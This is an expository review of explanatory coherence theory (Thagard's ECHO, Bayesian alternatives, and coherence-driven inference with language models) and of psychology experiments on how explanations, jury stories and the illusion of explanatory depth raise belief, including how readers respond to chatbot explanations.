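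ECHO can take account of how common things are, but the user has to enter the information. In an example Thagard takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a neighbour calls Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm has gone off. A burglary or an earthquake could explain the alarm, or the neighbour might be joking. When Thagard adds a radio report of an earthquake, ECHO accepts the earthquake and not the burglary. To represent that burglaries are more common in the area, he adds a "burglary rate" hypothesis that explains burglaries. The user would have to add similar hypotheses for pollen, job changes and missed deadlines.

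ECHO takes "A explains B" as an input and cannot check whether it is true, so whoever supplies the links can change which propositions ECHO accepts. Thagard knew that the principle of explanation needed some restriction, and meant it to apply to explanations that scientists actually propose. He remarks that a scientist who claimed that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets would be laughed off the podium. A person who reads a generated explanation alone has no audience to reject a bad one.

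The theory predicts that an explanation will fail to persuade readers who reject the link it proposes. A resident who thinks that managers resign for all sorts of reasons might reject the link, and the solvent claim would then stay at 0.36. The theory also predicts that a plain list of the facts will raise belief less than an explanation, unless readers make the connections themselves.

### Is ECHO a good model of reasoning?

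Thagard tested ECHO on famous scientific disputes, including Lavoisier's case for oxygen and Darwin's case for evolution. The modeller had to choose the propositions and links, already knowing which side had won. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* lists a 1991 commentary by Stephen Downes titled *Empirical investigation or rational reconstruction?*, which is a fair question about any simulation set up this way.

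Predicting what people will believe is a harder test. Ranney and Schank (1995), in *Protocol modeling, bifurcation/bootstrapping, and Convince Me*, describe work in which ECHO predicted in advance how believable people would find statements in a text. They also developed a method for drawing out people's background knowledge and assessed how closely coders agreed when turning people's reasoning into ECHO networks. This agreement matters because coders who draw different links can get different predictions from the same text.

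Other critics objected to the design. In *New science for old*, Mangan and Palmer (1989) pointed out that ECHO's principles lie outside the network, so no result can change them. The program cannot learn that a certain kind of explanation has often led to wrong conclusions. Mangan and Palmer proposed representing the principles as units, which would gain or lose influence according to how useful they had been. They also noted that ECHO chooses between hypotheses by comparing the activations of individual units, although Thagard's principle of system coherence, which he later dropped, was about the whole set. They suggested switching on one hypothesis at a time and choosing the one that produced the most coherent network.

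The network may not be essential, because one can define the most coherent set of beliefs without using a network to find it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott draws this distinction in the title of his commentary, *Optimization and connectionism are two different things* (1989). Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, does without a network by trying every way of dividing the propositions into accepted and rejected ones. A positive tie is satisfied if both propositions are accepted, and a negative tie if exactly one is. The most coherent division is the one that satisfies the most ties.

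#### ECHO and Bayesian networks

The main alternative to ECHO is a Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The network requires a probability for each effect under every combination of its possible causes. Four causes that are each present or absent have 16 combinations, and each combination requires two probabilities, one that the effect occurs and one that it doesn't, for a total of 32.

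According to Thagard, turning ECHO's largest example, Copernicus's case against Ptolemy, into a Bayesian network would require 45,348 conditional probabilities for its 143 propositions, and ECHO's links could supply only 469 of them. A Bayesian network's one-way arrows also make it hard to represent hypotheses that support each other because they jointly explain something. Pearl's method for such cases merges the hypotheses into a single unit with a value for every combination, which could mean 2⁸⁰ values for the 80 explaining hypotheses in the Copernicus example.

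Thagard concedes that probability is the better standard in principle: "probabilism reigns supreme as the epistemology of Eternal Beings". He defends ECHO on the grounds that people lack the numbers and the time to reason with probabilities. This is a good reason to think that people reason in something like the way ECHO does, but a weaker reason to trust the results. ECHO needs fewer numbers because it gives every link the same weight unless the user changes it, and the numbers it leaves out include those that make the solvent claim improbable.

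Thagard also expected the better method to vary by subject. He thought explanatory coherence would suit social reasoning best, followed by science, law and medical diagnosis, with games of chance at the opposite end. This ordering fits the experiments by Colombo and colleagues, in which statistics mattered far more for urns than for reports of studies.

The two methods also disagree about independent witnesses whose individual reports provide no evidence. Huemer's and Olsson's proofs imply that the witnesses' agreement provides none either, but Poston shows that agreement adds support under Thagard's principles. If one witness of unknown reliability gives a report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain it equally well. With several reports, Poston also counts the witnesses' agreement and the lack of any observed contact between them as facts to explain, which favors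 the hypothesis that they are truthful.

Poston regards this as a strength of ECHO because it captures the common intuition that agreement is powerful. But if the reports are worthless in the sense the proofs assume, a person who reasons this way will become too confident.

Whether such a result counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. According to *The General Approach*, a summary of Thagard's reply to his critics on a Middlebury College website, a commentator named Dietrich was unsure whether the theory belonged to psychology or to the philosophy of science, and Thagard answered that it should ideally belong to both. If the theory describes how people reason, its departures from the rules of probability may be accurate, since people depart from those rules too. But using it as advice on what to believe requires some further reason to think that coherent theories are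 true.

#### Does explanatory coherence lead to truth?

Thagard (2006) tries to supply that reason in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*. He admits that coherence alone is a poor guide to truth. In the eighteenth century, the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston was false, but it also explained rusting and breathing, and it was the best explanation available until Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced it.

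Thagard argues that a theory is probably at least approximately true if it also broadens over time by explaining new facts and deepens, meaning that scientists find out why it works. He defines an explanation as a description of a mechanism, which is a system of parts whose properties and relations produce regular changes. The germ theory of disease deepened when biologists discovered how viruses attach to cells, enter them and reproduce, whereas nobody found an underlying mechanism for phlogiston.

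One objection is that deepened theories survive only because scientists like them. Thagard replies that scientists also like broad theories, yet have rejected many of them. He thinks a better explanation is that the world really consists of layers of mechanisms, which different instruments can investigate separately. His evidence is well-known cases rather than a count of how often deepened theories have failed, and he allows that counterexamples may exist.

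A language model can imitate deepening in a single answer. When asked how the solvent causes headaches, it can describe a chemical reaction in the pipes and an effect on blood vessels, with each layer explaining the one above it. In ECHO, these layers would add support. But Thagard's test requires independent evidence for the lower mechanism. For viruses, that evidence came from microscopes and molecular biology. Similarly, he argues that a motive deepens the case against a suspect, but that there is normally separate evidence for the motive. The letter in which the manager explained his resignation would be such evidence.

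### Language models that build the network

People built almost all earlier coherence networks by hand. In 2025 researchers began to give the job to language models, in a method called coherence-driven inference. A model rates how consistent the propositions are with one another, and a separate program, an optimiser, searches for the most coherent way to divide them into two sets, one to accept and one to reject. The score of a division is:

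coherence = −(the sum of the weights of all links that run between the two sets)

Suppose a link of +1 connects "there is solvent in the water" to "the council was hiding the results", and a link of −1 connects that second claim to "the council had nobody to sign the report". Separating the last claim from the other two cuts only the negative link and scores 1. Every other division scores 0 or less.

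In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested whether models can build such networks. They generated sets of 5 to 23 propositions, such as "the kitchen is bright" and "the kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot", for which the correct links were known. They scored the models' networks for accuracy from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 when there were few links and 0.69 when there were many. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the test only covers simple relations, such as the conflict between "hot" and "cold". It doesn't measure how well a model judges whether one event explains another, which matters most for the water plant.

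Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to real disputes, including the Melian Dialogue, in which the ancient Greek historian Thucydides has Athenian envoys demand the surrender of the island of Melos. A model extracted 12 propositions and linked them, and the best division almost separated the Athenians' claims from the Melians'. One exception was the Athenians' warning that hope is risky for the weak, which was grouped with the Melians' claims, including one that the unpredictability of war gives them hope. Huntsman takes this to show that the warning coheres with the Melian position, but the model might have linked the two claims because both are about hope.

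The optimiser has another limitation, which Huntsman acknowledges. A division gets the same score whichever of its two sets is accepted, so the score can't determine which set to accept. Data priority can settle this if some of the propositions are observations, but otherwise a person has to decide.

In another example, Huntsman used models to analyse the meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. Six propositions concerned how to end the war in Ukraine, and the best of their 32 possible divisions put three on each side. The first side included the propositions that diplomacy was the best way to peace and that a ceasefire should come first. The second included the propositions that a ceasefire without guarantees was meaningless and that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and had consistently broken agreements. Huntsman accepted the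 second side because he considered the proposition about Russia an objective fact. If he had given priority to the proposition about diplomacy instead, the same division would have led him to accept the first side.

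## Do people believe a claim more once it has been explained?

Psychologists were testing whether explanation strengthens belief before Thagard published his theory. In 1977 Lee Ross and three colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have taken a particular action, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Hirt and Markman report in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that people who had explained an event then rated it as more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. Unlike the students in the conjunction experiments, they rated the event without its explanation.

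*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) set a harder test by giving people evidence and then discrediting it. Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw how each had chosen between risky and cautious options in several dilemmas. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Most of them then learned that the researchers had invented the pattern, had shown other students the opposite one, and did not know the true relationship.

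The researchers then asked for the students' own opinions. A comparison group that had read no cases expected successful firefighters to make risky choices more often than unsuccessful ones, by 26 percentage points. After learning that the pattern was fictitious, students who had explained why risk-taking helps still put the difference at 36 points, while those who had explained why caution helps put it at −1.

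These students had all written explanations, so in a second experiment only some of the 60 students wrote them. As one measure, the students estimated how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas.

| Students' situation | Read that risk helps | Read that caution helps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still believed the cases, wrote no explanation | 42 | −39 | 81 |
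| Wrote an explanation, then learned the cases were fictitious | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned the cases were fictitious, wrote no explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

Learning the truth closed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth among those who had. The effect of writing was clear when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures, but each group had only ten students, and on one of the measures the difference could have been due to chance. Students who wrote nothing also kept some of their belief, perhaps because they had explained the cases to themselves.

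The students had understood that the cases were fictitious and could describe what the researchers had told them, but they thought it had little to do with the real relationship. One student who had read that risk helps warned the researchers that the experiment would fail, because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues accept that holding on to a belief in this way can be reasonable, since a fictitious case might draw attention to a real mechanism or remind someone of real evidence they had neglected. But the two groups moved in opposite directions from the same starting point, and the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students had originally thought. By the end, the students also had no apparent facts left to rely on and no explainer to trust, so the result favours fit over both rival accounts. The result applies to explanations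 people write themselves, which may be more persuasive than ones they read.

### Treating a claim as true for a while

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He suggested that this happens because people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and judging how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they interpret the evidence in its favour, look for more support, and neglect the alternatives.

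In terms of the likelihood ratio, such a person estimates how probable the facts are if the claim is true but neglects how probable they are if it is false. Someone who supposes the town's water contains solvent can easily see why the plant's manager would resign, but nothing in the task prompts them to consider how often managers resign anyway.

According to an older account, people who have explained an outcome can easily recall arguments for it, and they take this ease as a sign that the outcome is likely. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, report research suggesting that the availability of causal arguments helps keep discredited beliefs alive. The two accounts are hard to separate because both imply that favourable arguments will be the easiest to recall when people make their judgment.

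Koehler's version has a clearer implication for readers. He argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it. Following someone else's explanation may be such a task, since a reader has to suppose that the manager knew about the solvent to see why he would leave.

### Explaining something else

If neglected alternatives are the problem, asking people to consider one should help. Earlier studies had found that answers people gave with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer to a question, then write down a reason for or against it before stating their confidence. Writing a reason against the answer made people's confidence more accurate, but writing a reason for it did not.

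Craig Anderson tried the remedy on the firefighter task in 1982. After learning that the data were fictional, some participants wrote a second explanation, for the opposite relationship. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reports that this significantly reduced the bias, although people still leaned towards whichever relationship they had explained first. Explaining both possibilities before seeing any data worked equally well.

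It was unclear why a second explanation helps. It might prompt people to reconsider all the outcomes, but they might also average the two outcomes they have explained, or become confused and choose the middle of the scale. To separate these possibilities, Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two outcomes. Suppose a pupil moves from special education to an ordinary class, where his work could improve, stay the same or get worse. If people average, those who explain "improve" and "stay the same" should make more optimistic predictions than those who explain "get worse" and "stay the same". If they reconsider all the outcomes, the two groups should make the same predictions.

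The results supported the idea that explaining a second outcome leads people to reconsider the first. It reduced the bias toward the first outcome even when the two were not opposites, and people went on to think of further outcomes unprompted. But this only worked if the second outcome seemed plausible.

Litchfield and Fan gave people an open-ended problem about employees stealing food from a burger chain. They found that writing several explanations made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for information, but could also leave them feeling that they needed no more data because they already had several good ones.

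Telling people about the bias may help as well. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*) gave students false scores on an unfamiliar task, then told them the scores were random. The students still judged their ability by the scores, but these false impressions generally disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs persist.

### Jurors and the order of testimony

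Jurors have to explain evidence that other people present, usually in a jumbled order. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn this evidence into a story and choose the verdict that best fits the story. For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), they interviewed people from jury pools who had watched a film of a re-enacted murder trial. According to a column from Alaska's Geophysical Institute, nearly half of what these people relied on had never come up in the courtroom. They had added their own claims to link the evidence together.

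Such additions are often motives. In a later study by Hastie (2008), described in *What's the story?*, 20 students thought aloud about lawsuits against large companies, and 15 relied mainly on a narrative. Among those who held the company liable, the most common explanation for its conduct was corporate greed.

According to Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, a juror's confidence in a story depends on three things:

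- **Coverage:** how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- **Coherence:** whether the story is consistent, plausible and complete. A story with missing motives or unexplained coincidences is less convincing.
- **Uniqueness:** whether the juror has another coherent story in mind.

An inferred motive makes a story more complete, and so more convincing, although by the conjunction rule it makes the whole story less probable.

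To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same testimony in different orders. Story order followed the sequence of the original events, and witness order followed the sequence of testimony at the real trial. According to OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011), 78% of the mock jurors voted to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. When both sides used the same order, 59% voted to convict in story order and 63% in witness order. The order of one side's evidence also affected how strong the other side's case seemed, as it should if confidence depends on uniqueness.

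Reordering testimony adds no observations and changes no likelihood ratios. In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that memory for the evidence was the same in every condition, which suggests that jurors who heard the scrambled version had not forgotten more of it. Of all the experiments on explanation, the reordering experiment comes closest to holding the facts constant and varying only how well they fit together. It doesn't isolate the effect of linking claims, because the jurors supplied those themselves.

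Other researchers have found the effect less dependable. Reardon, in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, found that members of the public who deliberated in one style formed more consistent stories for the prosecution when the defence's evidence was in story order, the opposite of the prediction. Pennington and Hastie also found that people reasoned through stories when they judged the whole case at the end, but not when they judged it after each block of evidence.

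A weak rival story may make people believe a claim more than they would with no rival at all. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports conviction rates of 42–45% when the defence told no story and 48–54% when it told a weak one. Chance could explain this difference, but Hastie's 2008 review cites other researchers who found the same pattern. ECHO also made the solvent claim stronger when its rivals were weak. Jurors might have a good reason to react this way, since a defence that offers a weak story probably has no better one. A reader who thinks of a weak alternative to a generated explanation has no such reason, but may still become more convinced of the explanation.

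### When the verdict changes the evidence

A story can also affect how people judge the evidence for it. Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, suggested in *Telling Tales in Court* (1991) that jurors give special weight to evidence that fits their preferred story and discount evidence that contradicts it. If so, evidence that leads jurors to prefer a story then gets more weight because they prefer it.

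Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found such a loop in 1999. They used a libel case in which a software company sued an investor over a message on an electronic bulletin board. Before reading the case, people rated general statements that bore on it, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. At first, a person's rating of one statement did little to predict their ratings of the others. Once they had reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to fit it, whichever side they favoured. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, and ECHO predicts it.

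Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. If fingerprints show that John robbed the bank, an eyewitness whose account seemed doubtful was probably right to name him. But whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper is unrelated to whether the investor meant harm, so no fact in the case could justify basing one answer on the other. Jurors also count the same evidence twice if they come to trust a witness because of their verdict and then become surer of the verdict because of the witness.

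Explanations can also lower belief. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Sloman asked people how probable statements were, alone and given a related fact. When the same explanation covered the fact and the statement, the fact made the statement more believable. For example, learning that many ex-convicts work as bodyguards makes it easier to believe that many war veterans do, because toughness could explain both. When the explanations differed, the fact made the statement less believable. Sloman concluded that the explanation for the fact had made the other explanation seem less plausible. It is reasonable to doubt one explanation because of another when they are rival causes of the same event, but the fact and the statement in his experiments could each have been true for separate reasons.

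### Do people mistake explanations for evidence?

For her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*, Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people for their views on questions such as why released prisoners return to crime, and then asked how they could show that they were right. Many described how their proposed cause might work. Someone who blamed unemployment might say that a released prisoner can't find a job, runs out of money and steals. Kuhn called such answers pseudoevidence, because they illustrate the theory without giving any reason to think it is correct.

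Sarah Brem and Lance Rips replied in 2000 that many people do know the difference between explanation and evidence. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) illustrates the difference with an argument about welfare. The claim is that recipients lack job skills, and the evidence is that they have difficulty getting off public aid. The explanation is that skills help people find well-paid jobs, which let them give up welfare. This explanation connects the claim to the evidence but is not itself evidence.

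Brem and Rips suspected that Kuhn's participants had offered explanations because they had no evidence available. When Brem and Rips asked people to imagine they could get any information they wanted, people described more genuine evidence. They concluded that people substitute explanations for evidence when evidence is scarce.

This reply is encouraging about people's abilities but less reassuring about generated explanations. According to Brem and Rips, people rely most on explanations when they have no evidence of their own, which is often why they ask a language model about a claim.

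### What an explanation reveals about the explainer

It may be reasonable to believe a claim more after someone else explains it, even though most of these experiments make people look careless. People who understand a subject can usually explain it, so a good explanation is evidence that the speaker is knowledgeable, and a knowledgeable speaker's claims deserve more belief.

Tešić and Hahn tested this idea in five experiments. In the first, 130 people read claims, for example that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Half also read an explanation, which for this claim was that people avoided the infected and that those with money fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them.

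In the second experiment, the claims came from a speaker in a dialogue, and 52 people rated both their confidence in the claims and the speaker's reliability. Explanations raised confidence from 51% to 62% and perceived reliability from 45% to 58%. Perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. In a third experiment, each person answered only one of the two questions, and both effects appeared again, so people had not simply copied one rating into the other.

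The last two experiments varied the speaker's expertise, so the person talking about the Black Death was either a senior researcher or a high school student. The fifth had 959 participants, enough to test whether the effect of an explanation depends on who gives it. The right-hand column shows the likelihood ratio that would produce each rise in average confidence.

| Speaker | Claim alone | Claim with explanation | Implied likelihood ratio |
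|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Expert | 65% | 70% | 1.3 |

A reasonable listener could show the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that informed speakers are right 90% of the time and uninformed ones 50%, and that informed speakers are three times as likely to give a good explanation. If a listener thinks a novice has a 50% chance of being informed, the listener should give the novice's claim 70% credence. A good explanation raises that chance to 75%, and credence in the claim to 80%. For an expert with a 90% chance of being informed, the same explanation raises credence only from 86% to 89%.

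The 90% figure is less decisive than it looks because the analysis assumes that perceived reliability affects confidence, when confidence may also affect perceived reliability. If an explanation makes a claim seem true because it fits, people will think better of whoever made the claim. Some participants reasoned this way about a speaker on vaccines, writing that his answer was what they would have said themselves. The experiments on expertise establish that perceived reliability affects confidence, but not that explanations work mainly by raising it. They also don't rule out that apparent facts in the explanation raised confidence, since people who read it were also told that the rich had fled the cities.

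Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, conclude that a story's consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the witnesses behind it. Inferences about an explanation's source can't account for the firefighter results, because those students came up with their own explanations.

Even when people do reason about the source, how much they should infer from a good explanation depends on how strongly explaining well is linked to knowing the subject. Tešić and Hahn tested only good explanations, and suggest that poor ones might lower confidence. That would be sensible if uninformed speakers tend to explain badly. A language model, however, can write fluently about subjects it gets wrong. If a source explains equally well whether or not it is informed, its explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 as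 evidence of knowledge, and credence in the invented example should stay at 70%.

Real models probably fall between these cases, since an explanation of a false claim may contain a contradiction or a detail that a reader can check and find wrong. The resident could test the model with a counter-explanation by asking it, in a fresh conversation, to explain why the town's water is safe. If that explanation is just as good, the quality of the first one was no reason to believe the claim about the solvent.

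## Why do people feel they understand more after reading an explanation?

A good explanation usually leaves a reader feeling that things now make sense. The resident who started with three separate facts about the town can now say how they might connect, and may take this feeling as a sign that the solvent claim is true. The feeling is often misleading, and psychologists have studied this mainly through the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

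### Rating a zipper, then explaining it

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Later they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that ratings dropped strongly each time people reconsidered them, and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

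People judge other kinds of knowledge more accurately than their understanding of how things work. They know fairly well whether they can name a country's capital, retell the plot of a film or cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion of understanding is more than ordinary overconfidence.

Researchers have proposed four reasons why people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. When people look at a device, they can see some of its parts working together, and they mistake what they can work out by looking for what they already know. They may also know what a part does, for example that brakes stop a car, and assume they understand the brake lines and pads as well. They find it hard to test themselves because they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would look like. And because they seldom have to explain anything, they have few past failures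 to learn from.

All four causes seem to apply to someone reading a chatbot's answer. Because the text is on the screen, the reader can mistake following it for being able to reproduce it. It may include the claim that solvents cause headaches by affecting blood vessels, but not how they do so. The reader has no independent way to tell whether the explanation is complete, and never has to write their own.

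*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another confusion, between knowing how to use something and knowing why it works. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker might ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. When researchers ask people how well they understand a device, some may answer the easier question of how well they know how to use it.

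### How large is the illusion?

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) measured the illusion in three online experiments. Participants rated six items, explained one of them, and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

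| Experiment | Item that people explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: devices only | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Second: devices only | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third: devices, nature and politics | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even among people who had only copied a text, so in the second experiment, explaining a device lowered its rating by only about 0.17 of a point more than copying did. The people who copied may have thought harder the second time, or assumed that the researchers would not repeat a question without a reason. The first ratings averaged between about 3.5 and 4.1, so people had not initially claimed great understanding.

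The drop for unexplained items is harder to account for, because trying to explain a zipper might show people gaps in their knowledge of zippers but not of snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a feeling of ignorance spreads from one subject to others, or that the illusion is a form of general overconfidence after all. They caution against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the results varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers felt afterward that they understood speedometers better and the other items less.

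Meyers and colleagues also mention unpublished work by Roeder and Nelson, in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings for other things by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so people may not have to fail at explaining something for their ratings to drop.

In Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, participants explained six devices and re-rated their understanding of twelve. Ratings again fell further for the devices they had not explained. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, including for devices participants had not seen before. Wilson also discusses whether regression to the mean could explain the drop, since people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more average one the next time. But this would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it should leave the group's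 average roughly unchanged.

### Borrowed understanding and chatbots

People can also feel they understand something because someone else does. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave people short news items about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. Readers felt they understood the discovery better if the item said that scientists could explain it, even though it left the explanation out. The effect disappeared when the item said that the information was inaccessible.

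Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 people, using news items about stalactites that hum and desert stones that melt in water. People rated their own understanding about 0.4 of a point higher on a five-point scale when the item said scientists understood the phenomenon, though this figure is approximate because the scoring method was unusual. They were also more inclined to say they had received an explanation. Jones and Haga take this as a sign that people had not misread the news items, but it could equally mean that some readers mistook the mention of an explanation for an explanation.

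A chatbot seems knowledgeable and is always accessible. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* tested this with 102 university students. They predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. One group asked a custom version of ChatGPT the questions and received answers the researchers controlled, a second group read the same texts directly, and a third read nothing. The gap between predictions and later ratings was largest in the chatbot group, which also wrote less accurate explanations than the direct readers.

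Both groups read the same texts, so the difference can't come from the facts in them or how well those facts fit together. The students may have felt that the chatbot's information was partly their own knowledge, or they may have read its answers less carefully than a text assigned for study. Each group had only about 34 students, assuming the groups were equal in size, so the finding needs to be replicated.

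In two experiments from 2026, with 223 college students and 290 online participants, some people used ChatGPT to find the answers to questions, while others thought about the questions without help. When both groups then saw new, unrelated questions, the ChatGPT users were less confident that they could explain the answers. This result differs from that of the study of 102 students but is consistent with it, because ChatGPT had not answered the new questions. Someone who relies on a chatbot might overestimate how well they understand what it has just told them and also come to doubt what they can do alone.

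People may partly notice when a model's summary leaves them with shallow knowledge. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. It proposes that people learn less deeply from a model's summary than from a web search, even when the core facts are the same, because a search makes them find and combine the sources themselves. The results, including participants' own reports, supported this. A chatbot may inflate people's sense of understanding compared with reading the same text directly, but not compared with a web search, which earlier research suggests also makes people overconfident.

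### Is the feeling a guide to truth?

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that scientists and laypeople alike treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, and that it affects whether they accept the explanation. He considers it a poor guide because it comes partly from overconfidence and partly from hindsight, which makes an outcome seem predictable once people know it. Trout concludes that the feeling is a valid sign of genuine understanding only if the explanation is accurate. If so, it can't help a reader judge whether the explanation is accurate.

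Ylikoski agrees with Trout that the feeling of understanding is fallible but thinks Trout's evidence is weak. Trout relied on a general bias toward overconfidence, and other researchers have criticised the evidence for that bias. Keil's experiments avoid this problem because they show a specific error in how people assess their understanding. Ylikoski suspects that scientists make the same error, because they have no expert answer to compare their explanations with and often have to judge work in fields they know only superficially.

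Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, not a feeling. People who understand something can draw correct conclusions about it, including what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the plant's manager actually left for a better job and would have resigned whatever coating the pipes had. A resident who accepts the solvent story, however clear it seems, will wrongly conclude that he would have stayed if the coating had been harmless.

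The feeling is still useful. Keil suggests that people use it to judge when they know enough to stop looking, which saves time because understanding anything completely would take enormous effort. A generated explanation may produce the feeling too early. The resident who feels that the resignation now makes sense has less reason to find out how often managers resign, which could be one cause of the neglect of alternatives that Koehler described.

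A feeling of understanding should change a person's credence according to how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones. If fluent explanations produced the feeling for 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones (invented figures), its likelihood ratio would be 1.3, and it should raise the resident's credence in the solvent claim from 8.7% to about 11%. If the resident wrongly assumed that only 20% of false claims would produce it, the ratio would be 4 and credence would rise to 28%. An unreliable feeling could therefore cause a large unjustified rise in belief if people treat it as evidence about the claim.

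### Overrating one's understanding and believing too much

People can overrate their understanding of a subject even when everything they believe about it is true. Wilson points out that almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. People who discover this gap should lower their estimate of how well they understand biology, but they should remain certain that humans need oxygen. People can also understand a false theory well. An eighteenth-century chemist, for example, could explain the phlogiston theory in detail.

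When told that scientists understood the humming stalactites, Jones and Haga's participants felt that they understood the stalactites better themselves. They also believed more firmly that the stalactites existed, again by about 0.4 of a point. The stronger belief was reasonable, since scientists are more likely to have explained something that really happens, but the greater feeling of understanding was unjustified, because participants had learned nothing about how the humming works. The statement about the scientists could have directly caused both increases, without either one causing the other.

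A better test is to lower people's sense of understanding and see whether their beliefs change too. Philip Fernbach and three colleagues tried this in 2013 with political policies. According to their summary, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who were asked to explain policies in detail felt they understood them less and became more moderate in their attitudes. Asking people to list reasons for their preferences had neither effect.

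This is compatible with the firefighter experiments because the tasks were different. Explaining why cautious people might make better firefighters takes only one plausible reason. Fernbach's group asked people to explain how a policy would produce its effects, and that kind of explanation can fail at any step. A language model answering a question usually gives the reader the first kind of explanation, or fills in the steps of the second kind so that the reader never has to attempt them.

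The effect on attitudes has not held up well. In 2021 Crawford and Ruscio published three close replication attempts, preregistered with methods and analyses fixed in advance, and none found that explaining policies made people more moderate. This weakens the case that felt understanding supports strong opinions, but it doesn't settle what happens with factual claims. Support for a policy depends on people's values as well as their beliefs about its effects, so they could keep the same attitude even after losing confidence about how the policy works.

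In 2018, Vitriol and Marsh studied the illusion alongside belief in conspiracies. An association between the two would not show that the illusion causes the beliefs. People who are generally confident might score highly on both, or believing in a hidden plot may make someone feel that they understand politics.

Felt understanding seems to affect whom people listen to. In an experiment that Meyers and colleagues published in 2020, people gave their opinions on economic issues and then learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain how an issue worked, people moved further toward the economists' view than toward the same view from the public. The same thing happened when they had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off instead. People who weren't asked to explain anything showed no such difference.

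This suggests that the illusion can lead indirectly to excessive belief. A resident who feels that the chatbot has made everything clear may give too little weight to a water engineer who disagrees. But losing the illusion would not necessarily protect the resident. After realising how little they know about water treatment, they might defer more to the engineer, or to the chatbot if they regard it as the expert.

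The illusion of explanatory depth can account for only part of any rise in belief when people read an explanation, because they overrate their understanding of zippers even without having read anything about them. The chatbot studies measured people's confidence in their ability to explain, not how probable they thought any claim was.

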